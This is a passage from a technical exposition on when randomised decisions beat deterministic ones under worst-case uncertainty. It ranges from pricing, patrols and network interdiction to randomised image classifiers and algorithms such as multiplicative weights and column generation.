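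The bound was much less informative for facilities with capacity limits. In that problem, the company decides who supplies whom after it sees the demand, which makes its cost convex in the choice of sites instead of affine. The bound left room for large gains, but randomising gained between 0.69 and 0.92 per cent on average over the radii from 10 to 200, depending on how scarce capacity was.

In the smaller instances of the assignment problem, Delage and Saif needed 1.24 seconds on average to find the best mixture but 527 seconds to find the best single plan, because the relaxed problem has no whole-number conditions. The mixtures contained between 17 and 167 plans in these instances, where the limit is 226, and up to 1,890 in the larger ones, where it is 10,001. A planner who wants fewer plans can stop the algorithm early, since its first few rounds typically produced more than 90 per cent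 of the improvement.

### Prices and product ranges

Guan and Mišić measured gains in pricing, using both artificial data and sales records from grocery shops. On instances built from the grocery records, randomising raised the worst-case revenue by as much as 92 per cent, the largest gain they found. In their example with a single price between 1 and 4, the gain was less than one per cent. The 92 per cent is not directly comparable with the 47 per cent in the assignment problem, because a cost can fall by at most 100 per cent while a revenue can rise by any percentage.

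Grocery pricing has both features that favour randomising. The shop chooses from a list of candidate prices, and prices that sell well under one demand model may sell badly under another.

A higher guarantee does not necessarily mean higher revenue in practice, because the worst demand model may not be the true one. Guan and Mišić therefore also tested random prices on sales data that they had not used to compute the prices, and compared them with the best robust single price list and a list optimised for one estimated demand model. The benefit in revenue depended on how demand responded to prices. When a given percentage change in price always changed demand by a fixed percentage, random prices earned more than the list based on one model and about as much as the robust list. When demand fell exponentially as prices rose, random prices earned more than both.

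A retailer can apply such a mixture without choosing a price list at random for each customer. If the probabilities of three price lists are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, Guan and Mišić suggest using the lists in 10, 15 and 25 of 50 regions, or for 4, 6 and 10 weeks of a 20-week season.

According to Guan and Mišić, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied which products a shop should offer when demand is uncertain, and characterised when choosing the assortment at random strictly raises the worst-case expected revenue.

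Randomising over assortments can help even without an adversary. *Assortment Optimization under the Multinomial Logit Model with Covering Constraints* (2024) studies a seller who must offer enough products of certain kinds. In one example with three products, the best single assortment is products 1 and 2, but the seller earns many times as much by offering product 1 alone half of the time and all three products the other half.

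A large gap between randomised and deterministic revenue can arise if product 1 is profitable, while products 2 and 3 earn nothing and attract most of the customers. A seller who must always offer two products then loses most sales of product 1. A seller who must offer two products only on average can offer product 1 alone half of the time. The ratio of the two revenues has no upper limit in theory, but the revenues were sometimes close in the numerical experiments. The gain in this example comes from relaxing a rule about the assortment, so it is weak evidence of the value of randomising against a worst-case parameter.

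### Network interdiction

In network interdiction, the decision-maker removes links from a network to reduce what an opponent can send through it, for example by blocking smuggling routes. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk-averse network interdiction problems* (Sadana and Delage, 2023) studies choosing links at random when the decision-maker minimises conditional value at risk, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

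In a network with two separate routes, the gain from randomising depends on the opponent's supply. Suppose each route can carry one unit and the decision-maker can block one of them. The opponent has s units to send, with s between 1 and 2, and divides them between the routes knowing the probability that each is blocked but not the outcome of the random draw. If the decision-maker always blocks the same route, the opponent fills the other and delivers 1 unit. If the decision-maker blocks each route with probability ½, half of what the opponent sends gets through on average, which is s/2 units.

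| Opponent's supply | Delivered if the same route is always blocked | Expected delivery if the blocked route is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

An opponent with one unit can move all of it away from a predictable blockade. With two units, the opponent needs both routes anyway, so hiding the blockade makes no difference.

### Patrols against poachers

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies mixed strategies to patrols in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples from a complicated distribution, predicts where poachers will strike. It was trained on records of patrols and illegal activity from 2010 to 2021. The rangers divide a fixed patrol budget among cells of one square kilometre, and the adversary may choose any distribution of poaching that is close enough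 to the prediction. Each case covers 20 neighbouring cells, and there are 532 cases for training, 62 for validation and 31 for testing.

The experiments compared the robust mixture with patrols planned as if the prediction were correct, using the park data and artificial data, with two patrol budgets. The robust mixture lowered average regret by 62.2 to 74.0 per cent and the worst regret in the test set by 59.1 to 79.0 per cent.

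These reductions do not measure the value of randomisation, because the comparison patrols were also random. They used five plans with equal probability, each computed from a different starting point. The improvement therefore comes from accounting for prediction errors and choosing better plans and probabilities.

The paper's theory even implies that a single plan would do as well as a mixture. It assumes that rangers can divide their effort in any proportion, and that the benefit of patrolling is concave in the effort spent on each cell, since the first hours in a cell protect more animals than later ones. Under these assumptions, spending the mixture's average effort in each cell guarantees at least as much as the mixture, even if the poachers know the plan. Randomising could still help if a patrol had to cover a cell completely or not at all.

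## What the guarantee assumes about the adversary and the decision-maker

Suppose the rangers in Murchison Falls can cover only one of two cells each day, and choose it by tossing a coin every morning. Poachers who watch the park for a year will learn that each cell gets half of the patrols, but this does not help them, because they meet a patrol with probability ½ in either cell. If an informer at the ranger station tells them the result of each toss, they can enter the other cell and never meet a patrol. The rangers use the same mixed strategy in both cases, but only the poachers with an informer choose their cell after learning the result of the toss.

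### What the adversary may see

The value τ* already allows for an adversary who knows the distribution but not the drawn action. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, call such an opponent oblivious. If the adversary sees the drawn action before choosing θ, a mixed strategy P earns only the average of its actions' worst payoffs, and

E [ min over θ of f(x, θ) ] ≤ max over x of [ min over θ of f(x, θ) ] = τ,

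because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Always choosing the best single action attains τ, so the value falls back to exactly τ. For the rangers this is 0, and for the car it is 0.3.

In an intermediate case, the slower driver notices the other car's indicator with probability q and then blocks that side, but otherwise knows only the probabilities. The even mixture of overtakes then guarantees 0.5(1 − q). Braking is better once q exceeds 0.4, so the mixture is worth using only if the slower driver usually misses the indicator.

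The adversary can also learn a draw if the decision-maker keeps using it. Suppose the poachers enter a cell every day and learn each evening where the patrol was. If the rangers toss the coin every morning, they can expect to meet the poachers on 15 days out of 30. If they toss it once a month and patrol the same cell all month, the poachers learn on the first evening which cell to avoid. The expected number of meetings then drops to 0.5 for the month, even though each cell still gets half of the patrols in the long run.

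Predictable random numbers have the same effect. Computers usually generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, called the seed. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can predict every draw. If a manufacturer installed the same overtaking planner with the same seed in every car, the owner of one car could predict what the others would do.

Even without an opponent, the draw has to be independent of θ. If a planner picked a side using stray pixels from its camera, those pixels might come from the same image that shows the slower car drifting left. If they favoured the left whenever the car drifted left, the expected payoff could be well below 0.5.

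### What a single draw delivers

Even when nobody can see or predict the draw, the mixture's 0.5 is only an average, and a single overtake may have a payoff of 0. Over ten overtakes with a fresh toss each time, the average payoff has about a 5.5 per cent chance of falling below the 0.3 from braking, whatever the slower cars do. Over a hundred, the chance is less than one in 10,000. The mixture is therefore easier to justify for a fleet that makes many overtakes than for a driver who makes only a few.

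That argument assumes good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Suppose overtaking into the slower car's path causes a crash, and the planner scores it −5 instead of 0.

| Action | Slower car steers left | Slower car steers right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake left | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| Overtake right | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Overtake on either side with probability ½ | −2 | −2 | −2 |

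The expected payoff of the even mixture is now −2 in both columns. The more often the planner brakes, the better, so always braking is best and τ* = τ = 0.3. More generally, if a blocked overtake scores −L, the even mixture guarantees (1 − L)/2, which is more than 0.3 only when L is below 0.4.

The choice between braking and tossing a coin therefore depends on how far apart the payoffs are. A planner restricted to single actions needs to know only the order of the payoffs, because any rescaling that preserves it leaves the same action with the best worst case. If the planner can also randomise, such a rescaling can change the choice. For example, taking the square root of every payoff in the original table leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises 0.3 to about 0.55, so braking now beats the coin.

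Sessa and colleagues assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This range can still represent severe failures. Adding 5 to each payoff in the table with −5 and dividing by 6 gives 0 for a crash, 1 for a clean overtake and about 0.88 for braking. A user who scores simulated overtakes therefore has to judge how much worse a crash is than a delay. Scoring a crash at 0 and braking at 0.3 means preferring an overtake with an even chance of a crash to staying behind.

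### Tossing a coin against ignorance

Randomising can clearly help against an opponent, because it hides the decision-maker's choice. It is less obvious why it should help when the decision-maker has no opponent and simply doesn't know the parameters. Economists have argued about this since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of bets on coloured balls and Howard Raiffa replied to him.

Saito (2014) sets out the dispute in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds exactly 50 of each. A bet pays 1 if the drawn ball has the chosen colour and 0 otherwise. Many people are indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the urn with the known ratio. Raiffa replied that they could toss a fair coin and bet on the unknown urn, choosing red if the coin lands heads and black if tails. They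 would then win with probability ½ whatever the colour of the ball, the same as with the known urn, so on this view they have no reason to prefer the known urn.

The unknown urn has the same payoffs as the two overtakes in the car table, with the colour of the ball in place of the steering direction. If the bettor could take a sure payment of 0.3 instead of betting, the payoffs would match the whole table.

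One of Saito's three objections to Raiffa's argument is that the bettor may not be free to choose the colour. In Ellsberg's questions comparing the two urns, the colour is fixed in advance, so the bettor cannot randomise over colours.

Another objection concerns the order in which the bettor evaluates the coin and the ball. Raiffa fixes the colour of the ball and averages over the coin, which gives ½ for each colour. A bettor can instead fix the result of the coin first. The bet is then on red after heads or black after tails, and in the worst case the ball is the other colour. In this evaluation, the coin toss removes none of the uncertainty. Saito regards both evaluations as legitimate and finds the second more natural for someone who thinks of the ball as drawn after the toss.

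His model includes both. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far the person believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. If every composition of the urn is possible, the value of a mixed strategy P is

δ · min over θ of E f(x, θ) + (1 − δ) · E [ min over θ of f(x, θ) ].

In the car table, the even mixture of overtakes is worth 0.5δ, so it beats braking only if δ is more than 0.6. The same condition applies to the slower driver who might see the indicator, with 1 − δ in place of q. Someone who doubts the coin therefore behaves as if an adversary might see the draw and respond to it.

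The doubt, and so a δ below 1, seems reasonable if the bettor suspects that whoever runs the experiment can swap the urn after the toss. If the ball cannot depend on the coin, the chance of winning is ½ whichever comes first, and it is hard to see why δ should be below 1.

Saito's remaining objection is that Raiffa assumes the bettor will abide by the result of the toss.

### Keeping to the draw

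If the coin toss selects overtaking on the left and the planner then recalculates the worst case, overtaking may yield 0, while braking is certain to yield 0.3. The same is true if the toss selects the right. A planner who reconsiders after every toss will always brake and guarantee only 0.3, so randomising helps only if the planner commits to acting on the result.

Delage and colleagues call this time inconsistency, and suggest ways for a manager to commit to her randomised strategy. She can let a third party carry out the draw, sign a contract with heavy penalties for departing from the strategy, or announce it publicly and put her reputation at stake. They accept that some people will see the inconsistency as a reason to reject any criterion that rewards randomising. They reply that many researchers and firms already use such criteria and may lose performance by ignoring random decisions.

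Formal results on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, differ with their assumptions about commitment. Saito reports that Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey show that a dynamically consistent person, one whose later choices agree with the earlier plan, has no preference for randomising. Kuzmics shows that a person who can randomise mentally, commits to the result and believes that it removes the uncertainty behaves as if indifferent to ambiguity. In Saito's own model, a bettor who can choose the colour demands a smaller premium for facing the unknown urn as δ rises, and none when δ = 1.

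Beliefs about θ do not settle the matter. A planner who thought the slower car was equally likely to steer either way would be content to overtake on the left after the toss, since this has an expected payoff of 0.5. But always overtaking on the left has the same expected payoff, so this planner would not need a coin. The coin is useful to someone who will not assign probabilities to θ, who is also the person most tempted to go back to braking.

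For a policy that many cars will use, the case for following the coin toss is strong. Cars that follow it average 0.5 whatever the slower cars do, while cars that reconsider get 0.3. Software can also commit easily, provided that it does not rerun the worst-case calculation halfway through an overtake. A single decision has no long-run average to justify commitment, and a person who cares about the worst case after the toss makes no mathematical error by braking.

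### Which risk measures reward a random decision

So far the planner has judged a strategy by its expected payoff. Delage and colleagues study other risk measures, first for a decision-maker who knows the probability distribution of the uncertain quantities. They call a risk measure randomisation-proof if choosing at random between two options never has a lower risk than the less risky of the two, and randomisation-receptive otherwise.

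| Randomisation-proof when the distribution is known | Randomisation-receptive |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | Expected loss plus semi-variance (the average squared shortfall below the mean) |
| Value at risk (a loss exceeded only with a stated small probability) | Expected loss plus semi-deviation (for example, the square root of the semi-variance) |
| Conditional value at risk | Expected loss plus the average absolute deviation from the mean |
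| Expected loss plus variance | Expected loss plus the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean |
| The largest possible loss | |

Randomising can even increase conditional value at risk. Suppose one option loses 1 for certain, and another loses 2 with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise. The average loss over the worst half of outcomes is 1 for each option, but choosing between them by coin toss raises it to 1.25.

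Delage and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a manager who has to pick one of five projects. Each project is equally likely to have a low or a high value, and the manager minimises expected loss plus semi-variance. The best single choice is project 3, with a risk of 0.05. Projects 1 and 5 each have a risk of 0.15, the highest of the five, but choosing project 1 with probability 63 per cent and project 5 otherwise lowers the risk to −0.054.

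The example is less persuasive than it looks. Project 5's low and high values are both the highest of the five projects, so anyone who prefers more money would choose it. Its risk is high because its low value is 2.32 million dollars below its mean. The mixture has a much lower mean, so the same low value is only 0.79 million below it. The manager has reduced the measured risk largely by making good outcomes less likely.

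This does not explain every case. Expected loss plus semi-deviation, with a weight of at most 1 on the semi-deviation, never ranks a project as riskier because it pays more. Even so, Delage and colleagues find two options with risks of about 1 each whose even mixture has a slightly lower risk of 0.990.

Ambiguity about the distribution changes the result. Delage and colleagues prove that, for every ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets some regularity conditions, there is a decision problem in which a random choice is strictly better than any deterministic one. Their proof uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, loses 1 dollar if the drawn ball has that colour and wins 1 dollar otherwise. In the worst case, all the balls have the named colour, so any fixed choice of colour loses 1 dollar for certain. A player who names a colour uniformly at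 random loses with probability 1/K, whatever is in the urn.

With two colours, a player who looks at the average over the worst half of outcomes gains nothing from randomising, because half of the outcomes are losses. With ten colours, the worst half is one fifth losses and four fifths wins, with an average gain of 0.6, while a player who always names the same colour still faces a certain loss of 1. This average over the worst outcomes, the conditional value at risk, is therefore randomisation-proof only when the distribution is known, which is why Sadana and Delage could find gains from randomising in network interdiction.

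The largest possible loss does not meet the conditions of the theorem. A random choice can select any action in its support, so its worst possible outcome is never better than that of the best single action. A planner who cares only about the worst possible outcome should therefore brake.

The theorem guarantees only that, for each risk measure, there is some problem in which randomising helps, so decision-makers still have to check whether it helps in their own. Randomising does not help when the risk measure and the set of options are both convex.

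### Randomised classifiers

Image recognition is a demanding test of these assumptions because the adversary can search through an enormous number of parameters. The defender's action x is the classifier that labels an image, and the defender can draw it at random from several classifiers for each image. The adversary's parameter θ is a slight change to the pixels, meant to make the label wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of images that still get the right label under attack.

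*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argued that a simple mixed strategy can improve on any deterministic defence, but its proof covered only some kinds of attacker. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extended the theory to attackers who may also randomise and gave an example in which every attack on a randomised classifier fails with probability ½.

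In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found that the measured gains came from testing against a weak attack. The standard attack changes the image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifiers' average loss. If two classifiers have weaknesses in different directions, the attack moves between them and may fool neither, even though moving directly towards one weakness would have fooled the mixture half of the time. Their attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's average accuracy.

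The new attack was tested on pairs of networks trained by the 2020 method. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, one pair had a robust accuracy of 61.1 per cent under the old attack, compared with 45.7 per cent for a single network trained to resist attacks. Under the new attack, the pair's accuracy fell to 40.7 per cent. When the probabilities were varied, the best mixture used the single network every time. These results are consistent with the inequality τ* ≥ τ, because the defender had chosen the probabilities by testing against an attack that missed the worst parameters.

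Three networks show how easily this can happen. Each resisted about 87 per cent of the attacks designed for the others but failed completely against attacks designed for itself. They seemed to fail at different parameters, which is when a mixture should help, but the tests covered only attacks on one network at a time. When Dbouk and Shanbhag looked for changes that fooled several networks at once, an equal mixture was 14.9 per cent accurate, instead of the 43.4 per cent measured with the old method.

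Later theory explains when randomising can help against a perfect attacker. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well, though it may lie outside the set of classifiers the defender was mixing. For classifiers that add random noise to the image, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness and keep the performance.

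With more classes, the answer can change. Suppose that cats, dogs and foxes are equally common. For each pair, an attacker can turn a picture of either animal into the same ambiguous image, but no image can be made from pictures of all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each of the three ambiguous images a single label. An animal is safe only if both of its ambiguous images are labelled as that animal. This is possible for at most one of the three, so the robust accuracy is at most ⅓. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible animals is right half of the time.

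Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such problems in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, and find that randomising can significantly reduce the lowest error rate achievable under attack. Whether it does depends on how the classes overlap. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the attacker can move all three classes to the same point. The optimal classifier picks each label with probability ⅓ and has an error rate of ⅔. If the classes are equally common, always giving the same label has the same error rate, so randomising gains nothing.

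The attacker can also be an ordinary applicant who changes a few details to get a better result. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove that the best randomised classifier in this setting is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, and is more accurate under certain conditions.

Recent experiments show that a randomised defence can be much weaker against an attacker who averages over the defender's draws. In *DRIFT* (2025), the attack estimates the average loss from several draws at each step. Raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered the defence's robust accuracy by about 6 percentage points for the smallest changes to the image and by about 19 for larger ones. For the largest changes, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, so a test with 20 draws may still overstate the protection. *Random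 Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that averaging attacks succeed in 70 to almost 80 per cent of cases against three earlier randomised defences, and that its own defence resists them better.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that another randomised defence has a robust accuracy of 76.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 against an attack that averages over 5 draws. It also tests the defence against other kinds of attack, but the results in *DRIFT* suggest trying more draws before accepting the figure as a guarantee.

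Evaluations can also underestimate robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) examines defences that clean an image by a random process before classifying it. Judging them by one draw per image gives very noisy results. When the experimenters saved the images from an earlier attack and retested them with repeated draws, robust accuracy was substantially higher than in the attack's original results.

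## Computing a mixed strategy when the objective is known

The linear programme for the best mixture has a variable for each action and an inequality for each parameter, so a standard solver can easily handle even the larger driving problem, with 121 actions and 11 steering angles.

The programme becomes too large to solve when each action is a combination of smaller choices, because it needs a variable for every combination. A campaigner choosing 10 people from a network of 7,115, for example, has about 10³² possible sets. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the programme needs infinitely many variables. Finding one good action against a fixed distribution over the parameters is often much easier, because it is an ordinary optimisation problem with an averaged payoff. Several methods build a mixture by solving a series of these best-response problems.

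### A simulated game

A decision-maker who knows f can play against an adversary simulated on a computer. In round t, the adversary holds a weight w_t(j) on each of the m parameters θ_j. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner plays a best response x_t, which is an action that maximises Σ_j w_t(j) f(x, θ_j).
2. The adversary multiplies each weight w_t(j) by exp(−η f(x_t, θ_j)), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

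Here η > 0 is the step size. Parameters at which the learner earned little keep most of their weight, so they count for more in the next round. This update rule is called multiplicative weights. After T rounds, the output is the uniform distribution over x_1, …, x_T, so an action played in a third of the rounds has probability ⅓. When the objective is unknown, GP-MRO uses the same scheme with estimates in place of payoffs.

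With η = 0.5, the game on the car table begins as follows.

| Round | Weight on steering left | Weight on steering right | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Overtake left |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Overtake right |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Overtake left |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Overtake right |

In the first round, both overtakes have an expected payoff of 0.5, and the learner breaks the tie by going left. Going left has a payoff of 1 if the slower car steers right, so the weight on steering right falls from 0.5 to 0.5 · exp(−0.5), or about 0.30. The weight on steering left stays at 0.5, and rescaling gives 0.62 for left and 0.38 for right. Overtaking on the right is now the best response. It has a payoff of 1 if the slower car steers left, so the weight on steering left shrinks by the same factor and the two weights are equal again.

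After any even number of rounds, the output is the half-and-half strategy. After 11 rounds, it consists of six overtakes on the left and five on the right, and guarantees 5/11, or about 0.45. The last action alone would guarantee 0, because it is always an overtake.

If braking had a payoff of 0.6, the learner would brake in the first round. Braking has the same payoff in both columns, so the weights would never change and the learner would brake in every round. The output would be a single action, which is optimal in that table.

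### How many rounds the game needs

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let g_t be the learner's expected payoff in round t under the weights w_t, and let S_j be the learner's total payoff at θ_j over T rounds. The adversary's average regret is the average of the g_t minus the smallest S_j/T. It measures how much the adversary lost per round by not putting all its weight on the parameter that turned out worst for the learner.

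To bound the regret, leave out the rescaling and follow the sum of the weights. After T rounds it is

W = (1/m) Σ_j exp(−η S_j).

W is at least as large as any one of its terms, so log W ≥ −log m − η min_j S_j. Round t multiplies the sum by the weighted average of exp(−η f(x_t, θ_j)). By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, this factor is at most exp(−η g_t + η²/8). Therefore log W ≤ −η Σ_t g_t + Tη²/8. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by ηT gives

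(1/T) Σ_t g_t ≤ (1/T) min_j S_j + (log m)/(ηT) + η/8.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when η = √(8 log m / T), where it equals √(log m / (2T)). The average regret tends to zero as T grows, so multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule.

Since x_t is a best response, g_t is the most that any action can earn against w_t. Every distribution over the parameters gives an upper limit on τ* in this way, so g_t ≥ τ* in every round. On the other side, (1/T) min_j S_j is exactly the worst-case expected payoff of the output. The output therefore satisfies

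min over θ of E f(x, θ) ≥ τ* − √(log m / 2T).

To come within ε of τ*, the game needs T = log m / (2ε²) rounds, with η = 4ε. For m = 30 and ε = 0.1, this is about 170 rounds. T does not depend on the number of actions and grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, m, so about 400 rounds are enough for 3,000 parameters at the same ε. Reducing ε to 0.01 with m = 30 increases T to about 17,000 rounds.

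A particular game may need far fewer rounds. With two parameters and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 139 rounds, but the car's strategy is optimal after two. The planner can use the weights to decide when to stop, without knowing the best mixture. The average of the weights over the first two rounds is about (0.56, 0.44), and the best response to that distribution earns 0.56. The strategy found so far guarantees 0.5, so τ* lies between 0.5 and 0.56.

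### Approximate best responses

Even a single best response can be hard to compute, but *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) shows that an approximate one is enough. If a solver always finds an action with at least a fraction α of the highest expected payoff, then g_t ≥ ατ* in every round, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The output guarantees at least ατ* − √(log m / 2T), so the solver's errors do not build up over the rounds.

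Chen and colleagues give the error term as √(2 log m / T), which is twice as large and so requires about 680 rounds instead of 170. They write in terms of losses, and call the solver a "Bayesian oracle" because it minimises an average over a known distribution, not because it involves Gaussian processes.

An additive error is a problem when τ* is small. For the guard with 100 gates, τ* is 0.01, and the formula gives 2.3 million rounds for an error of 0.001. Playing the game would actually mean visiting each gate in turn, which gives the exact answer after 100 rounds. The problem is worse when payoffs at some parameters are a million times larger than at others, because scaling all payoffs to between 0 and 1 makes the small ones too small to change the weights much.

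Kawase and Sumita deal with this by capping the payoffs. In the simplest case, they show that a cap of mτ*/δ lowers the randomised maximin value by at most a fraction δ. The loss is small because an adversary playing optimally against the capped payoffs puts a probability of at most δ/m on any parameter where some action reaches the cap. The decision-maker can set the cap without knowing τ*, using the earlier bound v/m ≤ τ* ≤ v. If the solver can also handle the capped payoffs, the resulting mixture guarantees a fraction α − ε of τ*, and the running time is polynomial in the number of parameters and 1/ε.

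### Turning the distribution into one action

A planner who dislikes randomising needs a single action that guarantees about τ. Chen and colleagues prove that computing the mixture and then extracting such an action is NP-hard in general, meaning that an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

In one of their constructions, the decision-maker picks k items. Each of the m parameters has k items of its own, each worth 1/k at that parameter and nothing at the others. Both a best response and a good mixture are easy to find. A best response consists of the k items that belong to the parameter with the most weight. Choosing a parameter uniformly at random and taking its k items gives an expected payoff of 1/m at every parameter.

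There are also shared items, each with a small value at several parameters. A single choice of k items has a positive worst case only if its items together cover all m parameters. Deciding whether such a choice exists, and so whether τ is above zero, is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The mixture, by contrast, is trivial to compute. Finding a single choice remains hard even when the number of items allowed exceeds k by a factor proportional to log m.

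Kawase and Sumita, using a different method, similarly show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of τ unless all NP-hard problems of this type have efficient solutions. This is true even when the payoff of a set is the sum of its items' values and the only constraint is a limit on the number of items.

A decision-maker can sometimes avoid the problem by enlarging the set of actions. If adding an item never lowers the payoff, taking all the items from all the rounds does at least as well as the mixture at every parameter. However, the combined set may be many times larger than k.

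In machine learning, the predictions of several models can often be averaged. When the loss is convex in the prediction, Jensen's inequality implies that the averaged prediction of the T models has a worst-case loss no higher than the expected loss from drawing one of them at random. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex in the prediction. The loss does not also have to be convex in a neural network's weights, and it almost never is. The averaged model may lie outside the original class of models, so the hardness result does not apply. The argument does not cover the number of wrong labels, which is not a convex loss.

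### Tests on corrupted digits and social networks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. They used four sets of corruptions, each containing the original images and three altered versions, for example with a tinted background or shrunk by 25 per cent. The learner's best response was a neural network trained on the four versions in proportion to the current weights, and the game lasted 50 rounds.

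The simpler of the two training methods gives each image a single corruption, drawn at random according to the weights. The other trains the network on all four versions of each image and weights the losses. The figures are the worst cross-entropy loss over the four versions, averaged over ten runs (lower is better). A classifier that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 2.30.

| Corruptions | Equal weights, simpler training | Updated weights, simpler training | Updated weights, all four versions | The same networks with averaged predictions |
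|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 2.06 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixel noise | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The first two columns differ only in whether the weights change, so comparing them shows the effect of the game. The game cut the worst loss by a third for backgrounds but by less than one per cent for pixel noise. Averaging the predictions of the networks in the mixture, instead of drawing one network at random, gave the largest improvement on this task.

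The second test concerned social networks, where the decision-maker picks a few people and the payoff is the number of others they can reach. In one experiment, the decision-maker picked ten people and the adversary chose among ten networks made by keeping each of the 103,689 links in a Wikipedia voting network with probability 0.01. A greedy solver found approximate best responses by repeatedly adding the person who increased the weighted reach the most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible reach, because an extra person adds less to a larger group.

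After 200 rounds, the mixture reached 94.3 people on average in the worst network, compared with 83.4 for the best of three simpler methods. In the other three experiments, the mixture's advantage was between 36 and 65 per cent. One of the simpler methods picked the single group with the highest average reach across the networks. In an artificial network of 100 people, that group reached 3.1 people in the worst case, compared with 36.3 for the mixture.

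Extracting a single action was sometimes easy in practice, despite the hardness result. In the first Wikipedia experiment, the best single group that the learner had played was 99.5 per cent as good as the mixture in the worst case. In the second it was 85.5 per cent as good, and in one of the artificial networks only 50.9 per cent. A planner can therefore check the worst case of each action in the support, in a single pass, before committing to a random draw.

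### Adding actions to a short list

The simulated game gives every past round equal probability, even though some early actions may be poor. Column generation instead uses the linear programme to choose the probabilities. It starts with a short list of actions and solves the programme for those alone. The solution also gives an optimal distribution Q for the adversary against the listed actions. The decision-maker then looks for a best response to Q among all actions. If this response earns more than the current guarantee, the decision-maker adds it to the list and solves the programme again. Otherwise, no action earns more than the guarantee against Q, so the current mixture is optimal.

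In the car table, suppose the list contains only braking. The guarantee is 0.3, and since braking scores the same in both columns, the solver may return any Q, say (0.5, 0.5). Overtaking on the left scores 0.5 against this Q and joins the list. Mixing it with braking guarantees no more than braking alone, so the guarantee stays at 0.3, and Q now puts a weight of at least 0.7 on steering left. The best response is to overtake on the right. Adding that to the list raises the guarantee to 0.5, with Q = (0.5, 0.5). Nothing scores more than 0.5 against this Q, so the procedure stops.

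As this example shows, a new action can leave the guarantee unchanged for a round. Each round still gives a lower bound on τ*, the current guarantee, and an upper bound, the payoff of the best response. In the first round, these are 0.3 and 0.5.

If there are also too many parameters to list, the double-oracle method keeps a short list of options for each side. In each round, it solves the game restricted to these lists, then extends each list with that side's best response to the other side's mixture. It stops when neither side can improve.

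Suppose the small game starts with braking for the decision-maker and steering left for the adversary. The decision-maker adds overtaking on the right, which has a payoff of 1 against steering left. The adversary then adds steering right, against which that overtake has a payoff of 0. The decision-maker responds by adding overtaking on the left, and the small game is now the whole car table. In larger problems, the lists will hopefully stay short.

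With finitely many actions and parameters, both methods end with an exact answer, because each round before the last adds a new action or parameter. In the worst case they may have to add them all, whereas the simulated game has a known limit on its number of rounds. The two approaches also combine well. The linear programme that Kawase and Sumita use to shorten a mixture can also raise its guarantee, because it finds the best probabilities for the actions already played.

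### When only the items' probabilities matter

When each action is a set of items and its payoff is the sum of the items' values, Kawase and Sumita avoid listing the actions. They solve the relaxed problem, as Delage and Saif do for the assignment problem. Each variable is the probability that one item is in the chosen set.

Three corridors join three junctions in a triangle, and one guard can stand at any junction and watch the two corridors that meet there. An intruder uses one corridor. If the guard always stands at the same junction, one corridor is unwatched, so τ = 0. If the guard stands at each junction with probability ⅓, each corridor is watched with probability ⅔. With 10 guards and 100 junctions, there are about 17 trillion ways to place the guards but only 100 item probabilities, one for each junction. The programme maximises the smallest expected number of guards watching any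 corridor. Each probability must be between 0 and 1, and together they must add up to at most 10.

To act on the result, the decision-maker has to turn the item probabilities back into a mixture of sets. For example, if there are two guards and four junctions, each with probability ½, the guards can cover the first two junctions half of the time and the other two the rest of the time. The programme may need an enormous number of constraints to describe which probabilities are possible, but the solver does not have to list them if a fast procedure can check any proposed probabilities and return a violated constraint when there is one. The same procedure can be used to recover the mixture efficiently.

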